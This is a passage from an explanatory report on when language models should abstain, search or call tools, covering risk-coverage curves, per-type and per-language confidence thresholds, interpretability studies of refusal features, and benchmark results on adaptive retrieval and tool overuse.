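| Decline every recall question | 50 | 5 | 10% |

The third policy requires only a prediction of the question's type, and it helps a little because recall questions are riskier here. Most of the fourth policy's improvement comes from predicting which recall questions the model will answer incorrectly.

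Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises the error rate too. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a common summary of this curve, the area under it. For a small set of questions, one can compute the area by averaging the error rates for the most confident answer, the two most confident answers, and so on.

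In the five-question example that introduced AUROC, the answers from most to least confident were right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. If the model gives only its most confident answer, then its top two, and so on up to all five, the error rates are 0%, 50%, 33%, 50% and 60%, which average 39%. Even a perfect ranking would give 29%, because three of the five answers are wrong. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the ranking.

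The best point on the curve depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) tries 99 thresholds on held-out questions and keeps the one with the lowest total of wrong answers and needless refusals. By that count, declining the 20 recall questions reduces the total from 25 to 15. But this rule treats both mistakes as equally bad. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, and the scores are accurate probabilities, the system should answer only when the score is at least 0.9.

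With a strict threshold, a model may answer very few questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 cut one method's coverage of TriviaQA from 45.7% to 1.3%.

### One threshold for two types of question

A score of 0.8 may mean one thing for recall questions and another for reasoning questions. These invented scores fit the same 100 questions:

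| Score | Recall questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 20, of which 18 right | 10, all right |
| From 0.8 to below 0.9 | 10, of which 7 right | 20, of which 18 right |
| Below 0.8 | 20, of which 5 right | 20, of which 17 right |

With a shared threshold of 0.8, the model gets 7 of its 60 answers wrong, an error rate of 11.7%. The rate is 16.7% on recall questions but 6.7% on reasoning questions. The model also declines 17 reasoning questions that it would have answered correctly.

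An operator who wants at most 10% errors on each type of question should raise the recall threshold to 0.9 and can remove the reasoning threshold. The model then makes 2 errors in 20 recall answers and 5 in 50 reasoning answers. It gives ten more answers than before with the same number of errors.

The shared threshold also works less well when the mix of questions changes. If recall questions made up 80 of every 100 instead of 50, its error rate would rise from 11.7% to 14.7%, while the separate thresholds would still give 10%. Salem and colleagues found a similar problem with easy and hard science questions. They set one threshold for each of three small models to keep the error rate at or below 10%. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions, the error rate exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials.

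Stated confidence can behave differently on recall and reasoning questions. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), models gave their confidence before and after solving a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration worsened slightly after it solved trivia questions and substantially after it solved logic questions.

Commercial systems have a similar problem across languages. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three interfaces that return a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. They sent each one 1,000 short requests in 51 languages and accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly classified a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English answer passed. Across all requests, 59% of its answers passed in English, 36%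 in Swahili and 27% in Javanese.

The answers that passed were rarely wrong in any language, so the main problem was that correct answers were sent to a person. A standard calibration check did not detect this in gpt-6-luna. The check measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, and a model can be equally well calibrated in two languages while being less confident in one. An operator should therefore check coverage and error rates separately for recall and reasoning questions, as well as for each language.

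### Setting and checking separate thresholds

To set separate thresholds, an operator needs a sample of questions with checked answers, sorted by predicted type. For each type, the operator then looks for the lowest threshold that keeps errors within the limit. Predicted types are better than true ones here because the system will have only predictions when it runs. If the type predictor mistakes some recall questions for reasoning questions, the reasoning threshold has to allow for them.

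A threshold that only just meets an error limit on the sample used to set it may exceed that limit on new requests. Yao and colleagues fitted a threshold for each language to a 5% error limit on half of their requests and tested it on the other half. The error rate averaged 5.1–5.2%, but the rate for an individual threshold exceeded 5% about half the time.

Salem and colleagues calculate the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with the errors in the sample, and accept a threshold only if that rate is within the limit. In the invented example, the 2 errors in 20 recall answers give an error rate of 10%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 28%. Even with no errors, the operator would need 29 answers to rule out a rate above 10%. With 300 answers, the operator could accept at most 21 errors, or 7%.

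These calculations cover one threshold for one type. To be 95% confident about both types at once, the operator can allow each a 2.5% chance of a mistaken approval instead of 5%. Choosing among many thresholds on the same sample makes a lucky result more likely, so the operator should also test the two chosen thresholds on new questions. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates based on fewer than 50 answers.

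The margin can reduce coverage a lot. Salem and colleagues' full method sets thresholds for each level of difficulty and for the whole set. In 500 trials without a change in the mix, its error rate never exceeded the 10% limit for Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B. But coverage fell from 84.9% with a single threshold to 47.8% for Qwen, and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. The error rates were only about 2%, so the method declined many more questions than the limit required.

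### Why a model replies "I don't know"

Models sometimes abstain without an outside threshold. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders to find out why. These are separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from thousands. A feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or tone.

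Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones, and the best of them worked for all four kinds of name. The known-name feature was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature on the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

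These features also affected refusals. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown-name feature also seems to interfere with recall. Some attention heads in Gemma collect facts about a name and pass them to the last token of the prompt. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model could normally recall facts about it.

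Another feature in a related model, Gemma 2B, predicted errors on questions the model did not refuse, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responded to phrases about undisclosed or uncertain information. A model can therefore have an internal sign of uncertainty and still give an answer.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active in any conversation with a user, and features for familiar names or known answers suppress it. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises and declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess.

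This mechanism can produce confident errors because a model can recognise a name but lack the requested fact. The full paper, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, gives a natural example. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to activate some known-answer features, which held back the default refusal. The model then made a plausible guess, a famous paper from his field. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

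The evidence comes from a few prompts, and the researchers often had to change the features far beyond their normal range. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so familiarity is probably only part of the explanation.

Whether a model abstains also depends on the kind of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) used questions about invented names, so the models should always have declined. They made up answers more often when the relation between the subject and the requested fact was close to linear, meaning that one fixed calculation turns the hidden state for almost any subject into a suitable answer. The paper suggests that this calculation can easily produce a plausible answer for a name the model has never seen.

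Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the choice to answer or abstain at the last token of the prompt. They took the model's highest score for a first token that begins an answer and subtracted its highest score for one that begins an abstention:

Δ = (best score for answering) − (best score for abstaining)

A positive Δ favours answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, meaning its most probable answering token was about 26 times as probable as its most probable abstaining token. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of Δ correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

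Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues traced these false positives to a small set of model components. Components in earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, and the opposing effect of those in later layers was often too weak. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the sign of Δ at choosing between answering and abstaining.

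This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which the model declines by default. The two groups studied different models and mostly different questions. Anthropic's examples were questions about people, while many of Nguyen and colleagues' questions came with a passage that lacked the answer. A familiar-looking passage may make a model more likely to answer, much as a familiar name does, but neither group tested this.

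### Questions the model can't answer and questions nobody can

A reply of "I don't know" can be right for different reasons, and each calls for a different next step.

| Question | What is missing | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| When was the botanist born? | A fact the model has not stored | Look it up |
| What is the train fare for two adults and three children? | The ticket prices | Ask the user |
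| Exactly how many ants are alive today? | A fact that nobody has | Explain that nobody knows |

A success prediction should be low for all three, so the operator can't use it to choose which step to take. A type prediction isn't enough either, because the botanist and the ants both seem to call for a fact. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction between reasons that come from the question and reasons that come from the model. They add a third group, human values, which covers refusals of harmful requests.

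The largest abstention benchmark, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), mainly tests whether models abstain when there is a problem with the question. It combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, while others leave out information, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or have an unclear meaning. The category closest to a gap in the model's knowledge contains questions whose answers changed after the model's training.

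The 20 models tested did best on questions with no known answer. On one dataset of such questions, they abstained almost every time they should have, but they almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. The wording of a question about the number of ants alive is enough to show that it has no known answer, but noticing a missing detail requires working out what the answer depends on. Larger Llama models abstained no better than smaller ones.

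These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can recognise gaps in its own knowledge. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. If a model declines to give the botanist's birth year because it doesn't know it, this kind of scoring counts the refusal as a mistake.

Other tests are better suited to recall. *I-CALM* (2026) uses PopQA, in which every question has an answer, so an abstention reflects the model's lack of knowledge. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about concepts that don't exist and finds that a model's behaviour on them predicts its behaviour on rare real ones well. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tests four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and GPT-OSS-120B, on SimpleQA and three harder exams. The models' decisions to abstain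 only partly match whether their answers would have been right.

The internal signals for different kinds of unanswerable question may overlap. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) used the difference of averages to find a direction for questions that a given passage doesn't answer. Adding it strongly enough made the models abstain in 96% of cases. The same direction helped detect questions that depend on opinion or lack a scientific consensus. However, the best threshold varied between datasets, as it did when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied their trivia direction to new questions.

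### Whether reasoning training weakens abstention

Training a model to reason can make it worse at noticing that a question can't be answered. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were trained from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics problems that the researchers had made unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, and often invented the missing numbers.

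Longer thinking did not reliably improve abstention. When the researchers raised s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 thinking tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems improved, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed. The models' thinking often included doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but failed to abstain.

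Training rewards are a plausible explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, and found that it abstained less after the training stage that rewarded answers a program could check. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, a guess can earn one but "I don't know" cannot. A prompt listing situations in which to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models in their tests, so part of the loss can be reversed without retraining.

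More recent results are similar. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and that this gap was larger than in the corresponding ordinary models. Part of the difference may be that the reasoning models were better at answering the answerable questions, rather than worse at abstaining. They also wrote at least as much before answering unanswerable questions as before answering answerable ones, so their worse results were not simply due to stopping too early.

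*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested GPT 5.4 on instructions for robots, each paired with an image. Higher reasoning effort made it abstain less often. Across six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object in the instruction was missing, but 2.6% when the instruction could refer to several objects.

GPT 5.4 is the newest closed model in these comparisons, so it is uncertain whether the latest models have the same weakness. The comparisons also focus on questions with missing or unclear information. For recall questions, abstaining less could be an improvement, because Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking helps models retrieve facts they would otherwise miss. Researchers would need to check whether the extra answers are right.

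## Deciding when to retrieve

When a system with a search engine gets the question about the botanist's birth year, it can look up documents and add them to the model's prompt instead of declining to answer. Searching on every question would be slow and expensive, so researchers have developed adaptive retrieval, in which a system searches only when it judges that a question needs it.

### When a search is worth its cost

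A search is worth making if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than it costs:

P(right with search) − P(right without search) > c

Here *c* is the cost of a search divided by the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth 10 cents to the operator and a search costs half a cent, including fees and delay, then *c* is 0.05.

Suppose a model has a 0.40 chance of giving the botanist's birth year correctly, and a search would raise that to 0.75. The gain of 0.35 is well above the 0.05 needed to justify a search, so the system should search. The model also has a 0.40 chance of getting the train fare right, but a search would raise that only to 0.42, perhaps because a web page contains a similar calculation. The gain of 0.02 is below 0.05, so the system shouldn't search.

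The predicted chance of success would be 0.40 for both questions. A threshold on that score would send both to the search engine or neither, because low confidence doesn't show which remedy would work. The rule for deciding when to retrieve also applies to other remedies. If working the fare problem again would raise the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.80, with a penalty of 0.10 for the extra work, the net gain would be 0.30, and the system should rework the problem instead of searching.

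A prediction that the model will answer correctly can still rule out a search. *To Call or Not to Call* points out that a tool can improve an answer by at most the amount the answer falls short without it. If the model has a 0.97 chance of answering correctly, a search can raise that chance by at most 0.03, so it isn't worth running when it would need to add 0.05 to be worthwhile.

Searching can also make answers less accurate, because the results can mislead a model that already knows the answer. In one experiment, *To Call or Not to Call* had GPT-OSS-120B describe 500 names and terms from real chat logs, with and without a web search. A judge model rated the accuracy of each description, and the researchers sorted the ratings into low, middle and high bands. Searching moved 154 descriptions to a higher band and 56 to a lower one, and left 290 in the same band. Of the 150 rated high without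 a search, 48 dropped to a lower band.

The average score was 0.61 without search and 0.76 with search every time. Choosing the better of the two results for each description in hindsight would have given 0.81. For GPT-5.5, the three scores were 0.85, 0.86 and 0.94. No real system could be expected to reach the hindsight score, because picking the higher of two scores raises the average even when the scores differ only by chance.

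### What can trigger a search

Systems can't measure how much retrieval will help before they search, so they use other signals to decide. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods, most of which rely on one of four signals.

| Signal | What it measures | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Question classifier | Patterns in the question's text | Before any answer |
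| Internal states | Signs of uncertainty in the model's hidden states | Before any answer for a probe at the end of the prompt; after drafts for some other methods |
| Token uncertainty | How widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens | While the model writes a draft |
| Agreement between samples | How similar several answers to the same question are | After several drafts |

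AdaptiveRAG classifies questions with T5-large, a fairly small language model, which chooses between no search, one search, and a series of searches with reasoning in between. This is close to type prediction, because the classifier uses only the question and not the state of the model that will answer it.

Entropy, a common measure of token uncertainty, is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two. Suppose a model writes "She was born in 1823" but is guessing the year. The sentence's average entropy may still be low because most of the sentence is predictable. The highest entropy of any token would reveal the guess, but it could also be high when the model is only choosing between two synonyms.

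FLARE searches when the probability of a token in its draft falls below a threshold, then rewrites the draft with the results. DRAGIN works similarly but ignores common words such as "the".

Checking agreement between samples assumes that a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned and to vary its answer when it hasn't. Dhole (2025), in *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?*, tested this approach on questions that require linking several facts. The system drafted each sentence of its reasoning several times and compared the versions. One measure divides the number of words that two versions share by the number of distinct words across both. For example, "born in 1823" and "born in 1832" share two of four words and score 0.5. If the versions differed too much, the system wrote a search query, added the results to the prompt and rewrote the sentence.

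Waiting for a draft before searching can lead to a better query. For example, a question about whether the director of *Promised Heaven* or the director of *Fire Over England* died first names neither director, so a system that searches before writing can use only the film titles. Once the model has written who directed each film and when one director died, it can search for the other's date of death.

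On 75 questions, Dhole's system made 4.6 searches per question when it searched at every step, and had an average F1 score of 0.58. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, from 0 to 1. When the system searched only if the drafts shared too few words, it made 1.9 searches per question and its F1 fell to 0.52. With another measure of disagreement, it made 2.2 searches and had an F1 of 0.56. F1 varied from 0.53 to 0.59 across three runs with this second measure, so the test can't show whether it reduced accuracy compared with searching at every step.

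The model was an old version of GPT-3. Generating the extra drafts also takes compute, and Dhole notes that always searching may be preferable when the search engine takes few resources to run.

### The comparison of 35 methods

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested 8 published systems and 27 general measures of uncertainty, all with Llama-3.1-8B. They used 500 questions from each of six datasets and a keyword search of Wikipedia, and counted a response as right if it contained the correct answer. The table shows some of their results for TriviaQA and for SQuAD, whose questions were written about particular Wikipedia passages. The numbers of searches and model calls are averages per question.

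| Policy | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: searches | TriviaQA: model calls | SQuAD: accuracy | SQuAD: searches | SQuAD: model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 63.6% | 0 | 1.0 | 17.6% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always search once | 61.0% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 31.2% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| AdaptiveRAG | 62.8% | 0.54 | 1.5 | 28.6% | 0.97 | 2.0 |
| FLARE | 64.8% | 1.39 | 2.1 | 23.8% | 2.08 | 3.1 |
| DRAGIN | 66.6% | 2.06 | 4.1 | 29.8% | 2.14 | 4.3 |
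| Rowen (agreement across languages and models) | 65.6% | 6.93 | 53.4 | 19.6% | 7.15 | 54.3 |
| Highest token entropy | 65.0% | 0.22 | 1.2 | 31.2% | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Similarity of sampled answers | 64.6% | 0.22 | 1.2 | 31.8% | 0.96 | 2.0 |

On TriviaQA, searching every time lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, presumably because irrelevant results led the model to wrong answers on questions it could already answer. When the two simple uncertainty measures were used to decide when to search, the model searched on only 22% of the questions and did slightly better than with no searching, getting five to seven more of the 500 questions right.

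On SQuAD, the model could answer few questions from memory, so search helped a lot. The same two measures triggered a search on 96–100% of the questions, so always searching would have given almost the same accuracy without the need for a first draft.

The benefit of selective searching looks small after subtracting the earlier penalty of 0.05 per search from accuracy. On TriviaQA, the highest-entropy method scores 0.650 − 0.22 × 0.05 = 0.639, compared with 0.636 for never searching. DRAGIN had the best accuracy, but it searches twice per question, which lowers its score to 0.563. On SQuAD, the similarity method scores 0.270 and always searching scores 0.262.

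These figures don't include the compute used to run the model. The published number of model calls for the similarity method is about one more than the number of searches, so it apparently excludes the extra samples that the method needs.

Repeated searches helped more on questions that link several facts. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy was 31.8% with no search, 37.4% with one search every time, and 45.6% with DRAGIN, which made 2.9 searches per question. After subtracting 1 percentage point of accuracy for each search, DRAGIN would still do better than a single search, but it would do worse if the penalty were 5 points.

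Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured self-knowledge, meaning how well each method's signal predicted whether Llama could answer without searching. DRAGIN gave the most accurate answers on TriviaQA, but its AUROC for self-knowledge was 0.52, close to guessing. Its accuracy probably came from making more searches with better queries rather than from predicting when a search was needed.

| Method | Signal | Self-knowledge AUROC on TriviaQA | Self-knowledge AUROC on 2WikiMultiHopQA |
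|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveRAG | Question classifier | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| DRAGIN | Token uncertainty | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| SeaKR | Internal states | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Average token entropy | Token uncertainty | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Similarity of sampled answers | Agreement | 0.74 | 0.63 |

AdaptiveRAG's results are consistent with the difference between predicting a question's type and predicting whether the model will answer it correctly. A classifier that uses only the question's text can detect that the question links several facts, which makes failure more likely, but it has little basis for predicting which single facts Llama has stored. SeaKR, which uses the model's internal states, did best on TriviaQA but did worse than guessing on the questions that link several facts.

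The simple measures did reasonably well on both. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues tuned such measures on one dataset and applied them to another, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but self-knowledge got worse more often and the methods tended to search more. All of these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters.

### When commercial assistants search

Commercial assistants usually decide for themselves whether to call a search tool. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested this with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about widely known facts, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half were about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which the researchers believed was after the models' training had ended. One of these questions was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10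 grams in New Delhi.

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 known facts. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions and none of the known facts. It was right on 38 of the 39 news questions it searched for. It chose "not enough information" on 90 of the 152 it didn't search for, though a search would probably have answered many of them.

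About 58% of the news questions included a year or a word such as "recent", compared with 1 of the 200 questions about known facts. All three models searched less often when these clues were missing.

| Model | Known facts | News questions with a time clue | News questions without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 34% | 2% |

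GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast evidently used more than time words, since they still searched on most of the other news questions. But the benchmark leaves out old, obscure facts such as the botanist's birth year, so a model could do well by searching whenever a question sounds like news, without distinguishing the facts it has stored from those it hasn't.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan also found technical faults in the experiment when they checked their code. They had meant to tell every model to search only for current information or obscure facts it couldn't recall. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction, and Grok's prompt contained a stray sentence about invoices.

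The code recorded a search by Gemini 2.5 Flash on every question, whether or not the model had searched, so its search rate is unknown. The code's test for searches by Claude 3.5 Haiku was unverified, and many of that model's answers suggested that it had never received the search results. The researchers judged the tests for the other three models plausible but did not check them against the companies' raw output.

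Newer models differ widely on ordinary requests. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts from real users to four models released between February and May 2026. They then switched search off and resent the prompts that had led to a search. Judge models rated the responses' factual accuracy on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Prompts that led to a search | Rating with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts the model didn't search on |
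|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 14% | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 58% | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 77% | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Searching raised the rating for three of the models. For Claude, it slightly lowered factual accuracy and relevance but made the responses more complete. Claude's high search rate alone doesn't explain this mixed result, because Grok searched almost as often and gained half a point. A different model judged each company's responses, so ratings are more comparable within a row than between rows. The judges' ratings were within one point of human ratings only 67–77% of the time.

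The experiment by Amani and colleagues can identify unnecessary searches, but it can't show when a model should have searched and didn't, because nobody made the models search on the prompts they answered without searching to see whether the responses would improve. Amani and colleagues conclude that the models are good at judging when they don't need to search, because their responses without a search were rated higher, but those prompts may have been easier.

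An assistant may also search at a different rate through its API than in its app. In past conversations that Amani and colleagues collected from 613 users, the four assistants searched on only about 3–6% of turns. Claude had the lowest rate in these conversations but the highest in the experiment. Search use rose over time, and the experiment used only opening messages, so some of the gap probably comes from older conversations and from follow-up messages that need no search.

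### Instructions and the model's own tendency

Companies also influence these decisions by telling their models when to search. Amani and colleagues tested how much these instructions matter by giving each of three OpenAI models the search instructions written for the others and counting the searches on the same 1,000 prompts. The instructions came from system prompts that outsiders had reverse-engineered and posted online, so they may not match the originals exactly.

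| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | With GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | With o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

o4-mini searched a quarter less often when given GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, but the choice of model mattered much more. With identical instructions, o4-mini searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. An operator who changes models should therefore measure the search rate again, even if the prompt stays the same.

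### Searching for answers that don't exist

A search is little help on a question that nobody can answer, such as the exact number of ants alive today, and it can do harm if it leads a model to replace a correct "nobody knows" with a confident guess. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these were about the future, some rested on a false premise, and some were ambiguous, such as a question about the capital of Georgia, which could mean the country or the US state.

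With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but they correctly abstained on fewer unanswerable questions, 47.7% instead of 54.7%. Most of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Without it, the average drop is 2.5 percentage points. Kimi K2's rate rose slightly.

The effect of search on resource use is clearer. Xie and colleagues count each token the model writes as 1 unit, each token it reads as 0.25 and each search as 500, then divide the total by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions. If a model writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and makes one search per question, it uses 200 + 500 + 500 = 1,200 units per question. If half its responses are correct, it uses 2,400 units per correct response. On average, adding search doubled the units used per correct response from 382 to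 765.

When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's limit from 0 to 19 rounds of searching, its accuracy on answerable questions improved most with the first round and stopped improving after about seven. The cost kept rising, and correct abstentions kept falling. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct response but increased accuracy by only half a point.

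The search results help explain why models don't stop. Models abstained 89–99% of the time when every relevant document suggested that a question had no answer, but only 16–20% of the time when every relevant document seemed to support an answer. Documents suggesting that there was no answer made up 13–22% of the results for unanswerable questions, because people seldom write web pages about things that aren't known.

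Prompts can reduce the problem. Telling six models that abstaining was acceptable raised correct abstentions by an average of 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many questions are unanswerable. If one in ten were, the prompt would add about 1.0 correct abstention per 100 questions and lose about 1.35 correct answers. It would also lower the cost per correct response, which fell by a quarter in the test.

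### Needless calls to other tools

Models also use code when they could solve a problem without it. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models GSM8K problems and let them decide whether to call a tool. For each model, they labeled a problem simple if the model had solved it without tools in at least four of eight attempts, and complex otherwise.

Without tools, six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, averaged 93.2% on simple problems and 16.4% on complex ones. With tools, their average fell to 86.4% on simple problems and rose to 46.0% on complex ones. Yet they called tools nearly as often on simple problems (0.53 times per problem) as on complex ones (0.58 times).

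The calls may not explain all of the harm on simple problems. GPT-5.2 made only one call per ten simple problems, but its accuracy fell by 4.3 points. For the calls to explain the whole drop, more than 40% of them would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one, even if each call was on a different problem. The tool instructions or a change in how the model presented its answers could also have lowered its accuracy. Some of the gain on complex problems may be due to chance, because a model that had bad luck in its first eight attempts would tend to do better in the next eight.

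Zeng and colleagues then measured ability more precisely, with 1,024 attempts per problem. The number of tool calls hardly depended on how often a model could solve the problem alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls even on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without help.

They attribute part of this to training. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a useless call does not lower it, and in their experiment calls rose by 65% as training continued. Adding a reward for efficient tool use reduced calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, without lowering accuracy. In the retrieval rule, the first kind of training sets *c* to zero, and the second makes it positive.

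### Knowing that a tool is unnecessary and calling it anyway

A model may call a tool needlessly because it misjudged the task, or it may judge correctly and call the tool anyway. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) separated these causes for 18 models in *From Knowing to Acting*. Their benchmark has 310 tasks that require external tools, 398 that a model can do alone, such as translating or summarising, and 368 that mix the two. An example of a mixed task is naming the capital of France and reporting today's weather there. In one run, each model listed the tools it would need without doing the task. In another, it did the task with the tools available.

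On tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5 correctly listed none 94% of the time. Yet on 39% of these tasks, it listed no tools in the first run but called at least one in the second. The figure was 45% for GPT-5.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on.

Other models misjudged which tasks needed tools. Qwen3-Max listed at least one tool for 87% of the tasks that needed none. Its 99% score on tasks that did need tools is therefore unimpressive, since it lists a tool for nearly every task. It still completed 96% of the tasks that needed no tools, so its needless calls seem to have wasted time more than they caused errors.

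The benchmark's labels depend on the kind of task, for example whether it involves live or private data, not on whether a particular model would fail without a tool. Tasks in the "no tools" group may need recall or reasoning, so the benchmark doesn't measure type prediction as defined above. The researchers also used GPT-5 to write the tasks and carry them out in trial runs, which may have favoured that model.

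A model might act on its judgement more consistently if it had to state that judgement immediately before deciding, as Qwen3-8B did in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. This would help GPT-5 more than Qwen3-Max, because Qwen3-Max's problem was the judgement itself.

### Predicting the gain

An operator can also use a probe to decide when to retrieve. *To Call or Not to Call* trained small neural networks on the final token's hidden state to predict whether a model would do poorly without a tool. On the task of describing names and terms, GPT-OSS-120B searched 30% of the time on its own and scored 0.72. With the probe, it searched 72% of the time and scored 0.76, the same as when it always searched. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched on its own and scored 0.70. With the probe, it searched 73% of the time and scored 0.79.

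These probes predict whether a model will fail, not whether a tool will help. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with very large numbers, Mistral solved 51% of the problems when it decided for itself whether to use a calculator, which it did on 5% of them. When the probe decided, Mistral used the calculator on 43% of the problems and its accuracy fell to 43%. Mistral evidently used the calculator badly, so it did worse when the probe had it use one on the problems where it needed help.

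*To Call or Not to Call* also trained networks to directly predict the gain from calling a tool, but these networks brought only small and inconsistent improvements. The gain is harder to predict than failure because it depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it, neither of which is known when the question ends.

An operator may not need to predict the gain for every question. One alternative is to take a sample of questions with known answers, run each with and without search, and group the results by predicted type and success score. In these invented results, only one of four groups justifies a search at a cost of 0.05:

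| Predicted type | Success score | Right without search | Right with search | Gain | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Below 0.5 | 30% | 70% | +0.40 | Yes |
| Recall | 0.5 or more | 90% | 92% | +0.02 | No |
| Reasoning | Below 0.5 | 35% | 37% | +0.02 | No |
| Reasoning | 0.5 or more | 95% | 93% | −0.02 | No |

A success score alone would not separate the first group from the third, and a type prediction alone would not separate the first from the second. The operator should repeat the measurement after changing the model or the search engine, since either change could alter the gain.

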